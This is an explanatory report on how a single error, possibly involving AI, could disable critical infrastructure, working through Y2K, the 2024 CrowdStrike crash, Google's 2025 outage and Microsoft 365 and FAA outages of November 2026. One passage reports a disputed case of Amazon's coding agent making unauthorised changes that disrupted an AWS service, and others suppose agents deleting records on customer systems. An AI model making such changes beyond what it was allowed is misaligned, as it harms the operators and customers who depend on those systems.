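# Could an AI error cause a catastrophic failure of critical infrastructure?

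## What counts as a super blunder, and how one error reaches many systems

"Super blunder" is an informal phrase with no settled meaning. This report uses it for an unintended error that disables essential services across several sectors or countries within hours or days. These services are critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose loss quickly harms a whole society, such as power, payments, telecommunications, transport, hospitals and the cloud computing that supports them. The worry is that an AI system could make or trigger such an error.

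Discussions of this risk usually draw on two older events, neither caused by AI. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. A generation earlier, people feared that computers storing years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000, a problem known as Y2K. In *Y2K Sent A Warning*, the historian Loeb (2024) writes that the CrowdStrike outage looked like what people had feared from Y2K, with flights grounded and bank accounts out of reach.

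Those events suggest a lower and an upper level. At the lower level, the scale of the CrowdStrike outage, several sectors are disrupted for days at a cost of billions of dollars. At the upper level, a catastrophe leaves tens of millions of people without essential services for weeks, or causes many deaths. Emergency planners already use something close to the upper level. *Surviving a Catastrophic Power Outage* (2023), from NIAC, the council that advises the US president on infrastructure, describes an event "beyond modern experience" that covers several states or regions, affects tens of millions of people and lasts from several weeks to months. Such an event also exhausts mutual aid, in which utilities lend each other crews and equipment.

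NIAC attributes the length of such an outage to physical damage. Engineers can usually undo a software error by restoring the old version or switching off the faulty part, so an error would probably have to wreck equipment or block repairs to keep the power off for weeks. The two levels therefore differ in kind as well as in size, and evidence for the lower level doesn't automatically apply to the upper one.

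Official definitions set a much lower bar than either. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, sets out its proposed definition of an "AI incident" in *Name it to tame it*. The definition covers any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads "directly or indirectly" to certain harms, including disruption of critical infrastructure. A brief outage at one water company could qualify. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) adds draft definitions of a "serious AI incident" and an "AI disaster". The word "indirectly" matters because in some of the most recent cases AI never touched the system that failed.

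An error also differs from an attack because nobody intends the damage. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), a paper on AI-controlled machines in infrastructure, uses "endogenous" for weaknesses inside a system, such as failing sensors or design flaws, that can trigger unsafe behaviour without an attacker. The business research firm Gartner warns of one such error, misconfiguration, in its forecast *Misconfigured AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country* (2026).

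Errors and attacks look much the same from the outside. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), several large companies and the National Security Agency (NSA) within six days, and social media users quickly blamed hackers and rogue AI. Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days* reports that every affected organisation denied a hack, and that in most cases a system upgrade had gone wrong. These are the organisations' own accounts, though a failed upgrade also makes them look bad. Attackers still contribute indirectly, because people who rush to keep them out make errors.

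### Shared causes and cascades

On 5 May 1983, Eastern Air Lines Flight 855, a three-engine jet with 172 people aboard, left Miami for Nassau. *Eastern Airlines Inc. Lockheed L-1011, N334EA*, a summary by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes what happened. At 9:15 a warning light showed low oil pressure in engine 2, so the crew shut that engine down and turned back. Then the same warning came on for the other two engines. Engine 3 stopped at 9:28 and engine 1 five minutes later. The aircraft descended without power from about 13,000 feet to about 4,000 before the crew restarted engine 2 and landed using only that engine, with no injuries.

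Three engines make an aircraft safer only if they rarely fail together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each engine has one chance in 10,000 of failing on a given flight. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or one in a trillion. But NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* found that mechanics had left the same oil seals off all three engines. If mechanics make that mistake before one flight in a million, the chance of losing every engine is about one in a million, which is a million times higher than the calculation that assumed independence.

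Failures are correlated when they occur together more often than they would if they were independent. A common-cause failure is a correlated failure in which several systems fail because they share something, such as a component, a setting, a supplier, or a model. The engines on Flight 855 shared a maintenance habit, and each would have lost its oil even if the other two had run perfectly. The NTSB also faulted supervisors for repeatedly failing to make mechanics follow the installation procedure, so the check that should have caught the mistake had the same weakness on all three engines.

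In a cascade, each failure makes the next more likely, usually by passing on load or bad data. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of the company's handbook for the engineers who keep its services running, gives an example with two clusters, or groups of servers. Cluster A is handling 1,000 requests a second. When cluster B fails, its traffic moves to A, which now receives 1,200. A can't handle that many, so its servers run short of resources and start to crash, and soon it is answering far fewer than 1,000. The software that distributes traffic then sends the excess to other clusters, which overload in turn. All this can take just a couple of minutes because that software reacts so quickly.

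Moving B's work to A is an example of failover, the automatic transfer of work from a failed or stressed system to a spare one. Failover is usually a good safety measure, but it causes problems when the spare has too little capacity. Google Cloud reported a mild case after a power disruption at one of its UK sites, when moving the work elsewhere slowed services and raised error rates across the wider region.

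Retries also add load. In another of Google's examples, a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second receives 10,100. It rejects 100, and the programs that sent them try again a second later, on top of the normal traffic. The server now receives 10,200 requests and rejects 200, then 300 a second later. The excess, which started at one per cent, keeps growing this way and may eventually crash the server.

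Cascades can also cross sectors. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* identifies electricity and computing as frequent "escalation hubs" because so many other services depend on them, but that doesn't show that a particular error would spread this way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats the initial failure, its spread, the failure of safeguards and the inability to recover as four claims that each need their own explanation. Separating them is useful for much smaller disasters too. If a thousand hospitals run the same AI model, a flaw in it could affect them all, but it doesn't follow that a failure at one would cause a failure at another.

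### How a defect gets past a careful release

The standard protection against common-cause failures in software is the staged rollout. Engineers release a change to a small share of machines first and widen the release only if nothing breaks. They do this to limit the blast radius, the set of systems that a single error can damage before a boundary stops it.

In 2025 Google released new code region by region and still had a worldwide outage. Willison (2025), a software developer, published extracts from the company's explanation. On 29 May Google began adding a feature to Service Control, a program that checks customers' requests against usage limits and other policies. Engineers saw no problem during the rollout because the faulty code would run only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one in that time. On 12 June such a change came in with some fields left blank by mistake,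 and Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds. In every region Service Control read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again.

The fault had been in place for two weeks. A latent defect of this kind does no harm until particular conditions trigger it, and the staged rollout tested the new code only under the conditions that arose during the rollout. The code had gone out one region at a time, but the policy data that triggered the fault went everywhere at once, so the regional boundaries gave no protection. The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026 also began with a latent defect. IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?* reports that a network change exposed a flaw in a fix that Microsoft had begun installing over the summer.

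### Why speed matters

A simple formula helps in comparing cases:

damage = rate of harm × (time to notice + time to decide + time to stop)

The rate of harm depends largely on how much of the infrastructure the error can affect. The time needed to notice and stop the process depends on people, alarms and whatever means of stopping it they have prepared.

Ventrata, a booking-software company, reposted Google's explanation of its 2025 outage for its own customers. According to that account, Google's engineers were working on the problem within two minutes, found the cause within ten, and had a switch ready to disable the faulty part at about 25. Cyber Security News adds that they deployed the switch within 40 minutes and that most regions recovered within two hours. In a typical region, then, noticing the problem took about two minutes, finding the cause about eight more, and stopping the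 harm up to 110. Perfect alarms would have saved less than two per cent of the total time. No human response could have reduced the number of regions affected, because the bad data had reached all of them within seconds.

A common cause started the outage, but an overload made it last even longer in one region. When that region's copies of Service Control restarted, they all queried the same database at once and overwhelmed it.

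A cascade is often hard to stop because the servers still running can't handle even a normal load. Google's engineers describe a service that runs well at 10,000 requests a second and begins to crash at 11,000. Cutting traffic to 9,000 will almost certainly not save it, because most of the servers are already down. If only a tenth of them are healthy, traffic has to fall to about 1,000 requests a second before the service can recover.

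The formula treats the rate of harm as constant, which is roughly right when a common cause hits everything at once. In a cascade the rate grows. If it doubles every five minutes, an outage that people end after 20 minutes does five times as much damage as one they end after ten, whereas the formula gives twice as much. This growth is the reason to use circuit breakers, which are rules or devices that halt activity automatically when a limit is crossed. They reduce the time to notice and decide to almost nothing, but they sometimes halt harmless activity.

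An AI system can act faster than a person can follow, which raises the rate of harm, but AI monitoring might also spot trouble sooner. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI and security in critical infrastructure, lists three related research questions: how fast failures involving AI spread compared with traditional cascades, when AI amplifies a failure rather than damping it, and when protective AI systems accidentally make a cascade worse.

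### Four roles for AI

The most obvious way for AI to cause an outage is for an AI agent to act on a live system. AI agents carry out actions, such as running commands or moving money, as well as producing text. A disputed example is a 13-hour disruption in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an AI-written summary in the OECD's incident monitor, attributes the disruption to unauthorised changes by Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Amazon blames user error. The disruption affected a tool that customers use to track their costs, and it falls far short of even the lower level of a super blunder.

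AI can also write or approve a change that somebody else installs. The arithmetic is the same as for Flight 855. If a programmer, a reviewer and a tester each miss one flaw in ten, one flaw in a thousand gets past all three when their misses are independent, but one in ten does when they all miss the same flaws. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that when similar AI models write, defend and test software, the three stages look like separate checks but their errors coincide. Researchers can measure how much the errors coincide, and experiments on whether different models make the same mistakes are the best evidence on AI's role in writing and approving changes.

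In the third role, many copies of one model, or many similar models, make the same decision at the same time. This can cause a failure even if no individual system malfunctions. For example, it may be sensible for one trading program to sell shares when prices fall, but thousands doing so together can drive prices down further and trigger more selling. The main examples come from financial markets and banks.

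Finally, AI can change the pace at which people must work. AI tools now find security flaws far faster than people did, and each flaw calls for a patch, a change to installed software. Entrepreneur reports that Microsoft fixed about 1,400 flaws in a single monthly update in autumn 2026, up from about 170 a year earlier. That is roughly eight times as many fixes to test in a month, and any of them might break something. The NSA and bank outages of November 2026 are possible examples, but they are the hardest cases to attribute to AI because patches broke systems long before AI was finding the flaws. Head Topics' *String of tech outages hits Microsoft, FAA, United, JPMorgan, Apple, Marriott* reports that the US director of national intelligence tied the NSA's outage to patches for flaws that AI had helped find, while Microsoft denied that AI had any part in its own outage.

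## One fault on millions of machines: Y2K and the CrowdStrike update

Y2K and the CrowdStrike outage each came from one mistake present on millions of machines. Each computer had the fault itself and could fail even if all the others kept working, so neither event began as a cascade. The events differed in how much warning people had and how they made the repairs.

### Two digits for the year

In the 1950s and 1960s, computer memory was so expensive that programmers stored years as two digits, writing 65 for 1965. The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem attributed the Y2K problem to this practice in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. Programmers expected owners to replace the software long before 2000, but many never did.

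Suppose a bank's program stores years as two digits and calculates a loan's age by subtracting the year it was made from the current year. In 1999, a loan made in 1998 is 99 − 98 = 1 year old. In 2000, the program calculates the same loan's age as 00 − 98 = −98 years. Depending on the program, it might then print an absurd bill, reject the record or stop altogether.

A bank and a tax office could have this flaw without sharing any code, because their programmers had faced the same memory prices and picked up the same habit. One maintenance habit had similarly disabled all three engines on Flight 855. The two-digit year was a latent defect, in the sense used earlier. Its trigger was the arrival of the year 2000, which every system would meet on a date known in advance.

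The most alarming predictions concerned embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and control equipment, because nobody could reprogram them without replacing the hardware. In late 1998 and early 1999, the projected failure rate for these chips was 2–3 per cent. Testing in the last months of 1999 suggested a rate of 0.001 per cent. Quiggin (2005) argues in *The Y2K scare* that few chips were at risk because a device that needed the correct date to work would already have failed whenever somebody changed its battery, since losing power resets the clock.

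Programmers could fix ordinary software by rewriting it to store four-digit years. A cheaper method, called windowing, kept the two digits and had the program infer the century. With a pivot year of 30, for example, the program reads 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029 and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999. This postpones the problem until the pivot year approaches, and it causes errors when two systems with different pivots exchange dates. Some organisations abroad set their clocks back instead.

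Nobody knows what all this cost, but the Senate committee collected estimates in its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). The US Commerce Department put American spending at about $100 billion, including a little over $8 billion by the federal government. Of two research firms, Gartner estimated $150–225 billion for the United States, and IDC estimated $134 billion for the United States and $320 billion for the world. The highest worldwide figure, $500 billion, came from a journalist at Newsweek. These numbers are rough, since one widely used method assumed a cost of one dollar per line of code. They also include some new equipment that companies would have bought a few years later anyway.

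### What failed, and why people still argue about it

Some computer systems failed on and after 1 January 2000. The Senate committee lists late Medicare payments, credit card companies that billed customers twice, faults in several local emergency phone services and a spy satellite system that partly stopped working. Abroad, the Hong Kong Futures Exchange had an outage and a nuclear power plant had problems that did not affect safety. The committee relied on sources it considered reliable but could not check the reports itself. Organisations fixed most of the faults quickly, and none caused serious disruption.

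The true number of failures was probably higher. Thirty-two countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, told an international monitoring centre that they had no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many there. Senator Bob Bennett, who chaired the committee, said people abroad had been too embarrassed to talk about their problems, according to Deseret News. But a national blackout is much harder to hide than a wrong invoice, so under-reporting doesn't change the overall conclusion.

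The committee concluded that the spending had been justified and necessary. Shortly after the date change, John Koskinen, who led the US government's effort, said experts had persuaded him two years earlier that the world as people knew it would end without more work. Quiggin accepts that the repairs prevented some minor problems but argues that most of the money was wasted. He thinks most organisations should have chosen "fix on failure", waiting for something to break and then mending it.

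His best evidence comes from countries that did little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and later that year its head estimated that only 15 per cent of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. Much of eastern Europe ignored the problem. A quasi-official British group advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Yet Italy had no more trouble than the countries that had spent heavily. Small businesses and schools that had made no preparations also reopened in January with few problems.

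The committee admitted that the quiet outcome abroad had surprised it and offered several explanations. Countries that started late could use American software tools and avoid American mistakes, so they did more in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realised. Multinational companies repaired their foreign sites and put pressure on local suppliers. Many operators switched to manual control over the new year or kept extra staff on duty, which let them deal with faults before anybody noticed.

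Quiggin replies that borrowed tools cannot explain much if, as in the official account, engineers had to check huge numbers of devices one at a time. He adds that if waiting and borrowing worked so well, Australia should have done the same. The first reply is persuasive, but the second is weaker because not every country could have waited for another to write the tools.

In a survey before the date change, more than 70 per cent of companies said they had already had Y2K faults, but the public had heard about almost none of them. This suggests that the flaw was real and widespread, but that most companies could repair the damage before it affected anyone else. Quiggin also points out that many systems use future dates or financial years, so the failures were likely to come at different times. Gartner had likewise estimated that only some of them would happen at the new year. Fix on failure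 works only if there are enough people to do the fixing, and staggered failures let the same people deal with them one after another.

The comparison with Italy makes it hard to believe that the full American programme was needed to prevent a collapse. But Italy did repair some of its critical systems, so the comparison doesn't show that doing nothing would have been safe. The evidence best fits the policy Quiggin favoured, which was to repair critical systems vigorously and fix everything else only if it failed. Neither side was neutral, since the committee had spent two years urging people to act and Quiggin had called the danger exaggerated in newspaper articles in 1999. Quiggin wrote in *Y2K*, 25 years after the event, that hardly anyone had changed their mind and that almost no peer-reviewed research had ever weighed the costs against the benefits.

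### How a content file crashed Windows

CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, runs a program called a sensor on each customer's computer to look for signs of an attack. Between new versions of the sensor, the company sends out small content files that describe the latest suspicious behaviour, so that the sensor can recognise it without a change to its code. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these files, Channel File 291, crashed the machines that received it.

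The mistake dates from February 2024, when CrowdStrike released version 7.11 of the sensor. This version could detect attacks that misuse named pipes, which programs on a Windows machine use to pass data to each other. The sensor compared inputs describing each event with the patterns in Channel File 291. The definition of these patterns listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

This did no harm for months, because every pattern CrowdStrike had sent out used a wildcard for the 21st input. A wildcard matches any value, so the sensor never needed to read that input. On 19 July the company sent out two new patterns, one of which required a particular value for the 21st input.

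The sensor kept its inputs as a row of 20 memory addresses, each pointing to a piece of text. When the new pattern called for a 21st, the sensor read whatever lay just past the end of the row and treated it as another address. Programmers call this an out-of-bounds read. The code checked that the address was not zero, a common test for missing data, and the leftover value passed. But it didn't point to valid memory, so trying to read from it caused a fault.

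Such a fault in an ordinary application closes only that application, and the user can reopen it. But the part of Falcon that failed was a driver in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory and hardware for all other software. According to Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024), kernel code can't fail and restart as an application can, and Windows has only limited means of containing the damage. The whole machine stopped and displayed the blue error screen.

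Security companies had reasons to accept that risk. A sensor running in the kernel can monitor activity across the whole system and is harder for malicious software to switch off. CrowdStrike's driver also loads early when a computer starts, so that it can catch malicious software that does the same. Early loading became a serious problem after the crash, because the faulty file was still on the disk and the driver could read it and crash again at each restart.

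### Why the tests passed

CrowdStrike had several checks, and they all missed the mismatch. Its automated tests of the new feature used 12 fixed cases, chosen by hand, all with a wildcard in the 21st place. A stress test on 5 March used a pattern designed to match any value. Between March and late April, the company sent customers four patterns, again with wildcards, and all of them worked. None of the four used the faulty part of the feature, so their success did not show that the feature was safe.

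Before each release, a program called the Content Validator also checked the file. It used the definition that listed 21 inputs, so it found the new file correct. A useful check would have compared the file with what the sensor's code actually supplied. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) describes the mismatch more simply, as a sensor expecting 20 fields and an update providing 21.

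Microsoft certifies each new version of the sensor too, but those tests use the content files that exist at the time. They couldn't have covered a pattern that CrowdStrike wrote months later.

A staged rollout would have limited the damage even with all these gaps, and CrowdStrike did use one for new versions of the sensor. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), a new version went first to the company's own machines, then to early adopters and then to everyone. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. None of this applied to content files, which the company classed as configuration data and sent out quickly because attackers change their methods quickly. A customer who had deliberately stayed on an older version still received the new file if that version was 7.11 or later.

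Defending against attacks therefore created the conditions for this error, although no attacker was involved. CrowdStrike says AI was not involved either. Its sensor contains AI models, but the company says the content files are separate from them.

### Seventy-eight minutes

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million Windows devices, an average of about 109,000 a minute. The real rate must have varied, since a computer had to be online to receive the file. It was early afternoon in Sydney but just after midnight in New York, so the file reached American servers that ran all night and missed office computers that were switched off.

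At the average rate of crashes, withdrawing the file after ten minutes would still have left about 1.1 million crashed machines. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to one per cent of those 8.5 million devices and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed. Releasing the file in stages could have limited the damage much more than reacting faster.

The 8.5 million devices were less than one per cent of all Windows machines. Microsoft attributes the wide effects to the use of CrowdStrike's software by large organisations that run many critical services. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) cites a Gartner estimate that CrowdStrike had about 15 per cent of its market in 2023. An error can evidently disrupt several sectors at once without affecting most computers, or even most customers for one type of software.

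TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* names airlines, health care and government agencies as the most notable victims of the CrowdStrike update. Insurance Business' *Parametrix* reports more than 3,000 cancelled flights and 23,900 delayed ones.

The most quoted estimate comes from Parametrix, a company that monitors cloud services and sells insurance against outages. *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) puts the direct loss to the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. The outage disrupted about a quarter of these companies, including all the airlines. A press release from Parametrix (2024) puts the loss at $1.94 billion for health care companies and $1.15 billion for banks. Airlines lost less in total, about $860 million, but the most per company, at $143 million, compared with $6 million per manufacturer.

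The total leaves out smaller companies, most of the world outside the United States and any losses that spread from the companies it covers to their customers, so the full cost was probably higher. It is also a modelled estimate, which Parametrix published only five days after the outage.

Insurers expected to pay only a small part of this. Parametrix put insured losses for the same companies at $540 million to $1.08 billion. Fortune (2024) gives two more estimates, $300 million to $1 billion from the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter and $400 million to $1.5 billion from the risk analysts CyberCube. Guy Carpenter also estimated that the outage affected fewer than one per cent of companies worldwide with cyber insurance.

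Software companies suffered relatively little, mainly because they tend to run their cloud servers on Linux, which the faulty file did not affect. Parametrix monitors about 6,000 technology companies, and 700 of them reported an interruption that day, compared with around 300 on a normal working day. Some earlier outages had produced more than 1,000 reports. If Linux machines had crashed as well, the online services that others rely on would have gone down too, and the losses would have spread much further.

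### Repair by hand

Withdrawing the file protected only the computers that had not yet received it. The others already had it on their disks, and CrowdStrike couldn't reliably send a correction to a machine that kept crashing. GeekWire reports that the company recommended starting the computer in safe mode, a reduced form of Windows that leaves out most added software, and deleting the file. The repair took only a few steps, but somebody had to do it on each of millions of computers in airports, hospitals and offices.

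In a note to customers, Microsoft (2024) said it had more than 5,000 support engineers working around the clock and had released a recovery tool. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97 per cent of the usual number of Windows sensors were online by the afternoon of 24 July, California time, and about 99 per cent by 29 July, a level within the normal weekly variation. The 24 July count came almost six days after the release, more than 100 times as long as the file was live.

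Those percentages make the recovery look a little faster than it was, because they count every Windows sensor, including those on machines that never crashed. If half of the machines had crashed, a three per cent shortfall overall would mean that six per cent of the crashed machines were still down.

The formula given earlier needs adjusting for this outage, because crashed machines stayed down after the spread had stopped. It makes more sense to multiply the number of crashed machines by the average time they stayed down. If the average machine was down for 24 hours and the crashes came at a steady rate, an average of only 39 minutes of that downtime, or less than three per cent, fell within the 78 minutes when the file was live. The rest of the downtime depended on how quickly people could get to the machines. Parametrix found that industries relying on physical computers recovered more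 slowly than those using cloud services. In Google's 2025 outage, by contrast, engineers could switch off the faulty part remotely.

### What the companies changed

CrowdStrike began the technical repairs on the day of the outage. According to its root cause analysis, by 25 July the company had added code that stops the sensor from reading past the end of its inputs, and by 27 July it had added a check that rejects any definition with the wrong number of inputs. It planned to update older versions of the sensor by 9 August and fix the Content Validator by 19 August. It also hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code.

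These repairs prevent the same fault from happening again, but the next fault will probably be different. To protect against faults more generally, CrowdStrike now releases content files in stages. Each new pattern goes to a small group of machines first and then to larger and larger groups, with a wait after each step so that engineers can check for problems. Customers can also decide when and where to install the files. Releasing files this way somewhat delays the detection of new kinds of attack.

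Microsoft responded by trying to reduce the amount of security software in the kernel. In July 2024 it recommended that vendors keep only a small part there, to collect data and block threats, and move the rest to the ordinary part of Windows, where a program that crashes can restart. The software moved there would include the code that updates and reads content files, the job that failed in July. That September, Security Boulevard's *After CrowdStrike Crash, Microsoft Mulls New Windows Security Tools* (2024) reported that Microsoft was planning new ways for security products to work outside the kernel. CRN reported that David Weston, the Microsoft executive in charge of operating system security, was still working with rival vendors on safer deployment in 2025.

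All these changes concern security software on Windows. Google's outage came almost 11 months after CrowdStrike's. Like CrowdStrike, Google had released code in stages but sent data everywhere at once.

### Which of the two an AI error would resemble

The clearest difference between the two events is that organisations knew about Y2K in advance, while CrowdStrike's customers had no warning. According to a later account in The Canberra Times, the Australian Treasury noted before the date change that Y2K, unlike most economic disturbances, had a precisely known date, which gave firms time to plan. Organisations worked on it for about five years and had extra staff on duty on the night. But the Y2K flaw was scattered through countless programs written by different people, whereas CrowdStrike's engineers had a single file to find and withdraw.

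An error in a widely used AI model could resemble either Y2K or the CrowdStrike failure, depending on how people use the model. Many organisations use models that run on the developer's servers. If the developer installs a faulty new version, every customer could get it within minutes, much as CrowdStrike's customers got the faulty file. Recovery should be easier, because the developer can restore the old version without touching the customers' computers. But this would not undo what the model had already done. If an AI agent had deleted records or changed settings on thousands of customers' systems, people would have to repair those systems one at a time, and the outage would last about as long as the repairs.

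AI models that write software could cause a problem closer to Y2K. Suppose a popular model makes the same subtle mistake whenever programmers ask it for a certain kind of function. The mistake would end up in the software of unrelated companies, just as the two-digit year did. No supplier could withdraw it, and nobody would have a list of the affected programs. Using several models would help only if they make different mistakes.

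Flaws scattered in this way can cause a super blunder only if they share a trigger. Otherwise they would appear at different times, and fix on failure would deal with most of them, as it seems to have done for small businesses in 2000. The danger is a shared trigger that nobody has foreseen, such as an unusual date or a change to a service that all the programs use. Engineers would then have to search through as many programs as they did for Y2K, but only after the systems had failed.

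## Overload that spread through a network: Microsoft 365 and US air traffic control, November 2026

Two outages in November 2026 spread by overload, unlike the CrowdStrike outage, in which each computer crashed because of a file on its own disk. On Thursday 12 November, Microsoft's email service failed around the world for almost 24 hours. The next afternoon, the FAA halted departures across the United States for more than four hours. Microsoft says AI played no part in its outage, and the FAA's findings concern a technician, a router and a faulty cable. The cases still matter for AI because they show how a routine action that people could easily leave to an AI system can bring down a network.

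### A dormant fault in Microsoft's gateway

Many Microsoft 365 services receive user traffic through gateway servers. Microsoft runs two separate gateway systems, so many services can switch to the other when one has trouble. Exchange Online, the email and calendar service behind Outlook, depends on the primary gateway and couldn't switch during the outage.

In July 2026 Microsoft began installing a fix for an earlier problem on these servers. The fix contained a defect that iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* identifies as lock contention, in which many tasks queue for the same shared resource. A lock lets only one task at a time use a resource, such as a list of open connections. If each task holds the lock for a thousandth of a second, the server can finish at most 1,000 of these tasks a second, however powerful it is. The lock does no harm unless tasks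 arrive faster than that, in which case the queue keeps growing until the server runs out of resources and stops answering.

Microsoft released the fix in stages over several weeks and then ran it worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Its laboratory tests also missed the defect. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) quotes Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice-president, as explaining that the tests focused on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, while the contention is worse on newer machines with more. More cores let more tasks compete for the lock at once. The strongest machines were therefore the most vulnerable to this defect, although one would normally expect weaker machines to fail first.

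Microsoft's final account, *Post Incident Report* (2026), says three conditions together exposed the defect: the gateway had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved onto it, and North American traffic was at its peak. Nearly 14 per cent of the servers were out of service. Microsoft first blamed an unrelated problem the day before, but now attributes this to planned maintenance. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that an automatic system moved the Teams traffic at 01:07 UTC. This was a normal failover, about 15 hours before serious problems began.

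### How each failure overloaded the next server

When a gateway server stops answering, Microsoft's traffic system automatically sends its users to servers that still work. This can make the problem worse. Suppose a gateway has 100 servers, each able to carry one unit of traffic, and a defect makes a server fail when it is more than 90 per cent busy. The servers share 80 units of traffic equally.

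| Servers working | Load on each server | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | Nothing |
| 86 | 93% | The defect can trigger, and one server fails |
| 85 | 94% | Another fails |
| 80 | 100% | Another fails |
| 79 | 101% | Even servers without the defect would be overloaded |
| 40 | 200% | The rest fail |

The defect has to disable only seven of the 86 servers. The remaining 79 would then have 80 units of traffic to carry, and ordinary overload would bring them down even if somebody removed the defect at that moment. No single condition is enough to start this process. If traffic were 70 units, as it might have been before another service moved in, the 86 servers would be only 81 per cent busy. Without the defect, they would carry all 80 units.

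Refusing a little traffic early would prevent the collapse. If the gateway turned away 3 of the 80 units before the first failure, the 86 servers would be just under 90 per cent busy and keep running. If it waited until only 20 servers were left, it would have to turn away 62 units. A system that always sends every user to another server can therefore turn a four per cent shortage of capacity into a total outage.

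On 12 November the real cascade reached its worst point in less than two hours, when more than 80 per cent of servers were unresponsive. The sources disagree about whether that figure is worldwide. Lamanna wrote that the defect appeared "across our fleet", which suggests that it is, and most news reports treated it that way. But El Cronista, summarising Microsoft's final report, gives it as the share of servers in North America. The regional figure is more likely to be right because the final report replaced the preliminary findings. The worldwide share may therefore have been well below 80 per cent, although users lost service all over the world.

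Barriers between groups of servers should have prevented that. Suppose the 100 servers in the example are divided into ten groups of ten, each group handles 8 units of traffic, and no group can pass traffic to another. If the 14 missing servers come from two groups, seven from each, those groups each have three servers left for 8 units, so they fail. The other eight groups stay at 80 per cent of capacity, and four-fifths of the users notice nothing.

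If the servers had no defect, such barriers would cut off a fifth of the users, whereas letting traffic cross between groups would keep everyone connected. Operators therefore have a good reason to let traffic cross, but doing so also lets a fault spread. Microsoft had divided its gateway into thousands of these groups, which it calls capacity units, but the barriers between them failed. In his post, Lamanna attributed this to "a separate issue" without describing it.

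Microsoft's own report describes the three conditions together as "within normal operating parameters", so Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) is only partly fair in treating the outage as a rare coincidence. Three months without an outage were also weak evidence that the fix was safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gateway is short of servers on one weekday in 20 and, independently, carries Teams traffic on one weekday in 20. Both then happen on one weekday in 400, and the daily peak supplies the third condition. The chance of three months (65 weekdays) without an outage is about 85 per cent, but the chance of an outage within a year is almost half.

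### Why the repair took a day

Engineers received a high-priority alert at about 16:20 UTC, just as the outage began, but finding the cause was much harder. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage*, which draws on the preliminary report, gives a timeline in Australian time, converted here to UTC. Microsoft did not establish until 19:20 that traffic had not risen and that the problem was missing servers. Engineers identified the competing processes at about 00:30, eight hours after the first alert. The main disruption ended at 16:10 on 13 November, after 23 hours and 50 minutes.

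Microsoft's engineers spent about a third of the time working out what was wrong and the rest stopping it. Google's engineers could switch off the faulty part in 2025, but Microsoft's tools for undoing a change could not quickly remove the July fix because it was several months old. Such tools work best on the latest release, and by November other changes had probably followed the fix. Microsoft's engineers had to write a new update that restored the earlier code.

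Installing the update was also slow. Engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, apply the update, restart it again and return it to the gateway. They worked on large groups at a time, sometimes more than half the servers in a region. Mint (2026) reports that servers returning to service immediately received the backlog of requests, and some stopped responding again. Microsoft's automated recovery system couldn't handle so many failures at once because its designers had not planned for them. The service began to stabilise only after engineers removed the faulty change and switched off some of the automatic redirection.

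But failover also limited the damage. Teams, OneDrive, SharePoint and the Office applications could move to the other gateway and recovered earlier, and Teams chats and meetings worked for most of the outage. Microsoft still needed some form of failover. The Teams move on the morning of 12 November added load to a gateway that was already short of servers, but later moves reduced its load.

### What the email outage cost

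About 430 million people use Microsoft 365, and people in 74 countries and territories reported problems within an hour. Hospitals were among the worst affected. According to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026), the outage reached hundreds of hospitals, doctors' practices and community services in Britain's National Health Service. Some hospitals cancelled operations, some staff went back to paper records, and the outage disrupted urgent referrals, including those for cancer. Unity Health Toronto, a Canadian hospital group, declared a "code grey", its signal for an infrastructure failure.

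Courts in Singapore and the Philippines also had trouble. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* notes that some British police forces had problems with email and online crime reports, although people could still phone for help.

The Anderson Economic Group, an American consultancy, estimated losses of about $7 billion. IBTimes Australia reports the figure without explaining the method, so it is hard to judge. It works out to about $16 for each of 430 million users, which is plausible for a day without email. We can't tell from the available estimates whether this outage cost more than the CrowdStrike one, because Parametrix's $5.4 billion estimate for CrowdStrike covered only the largest American companies.

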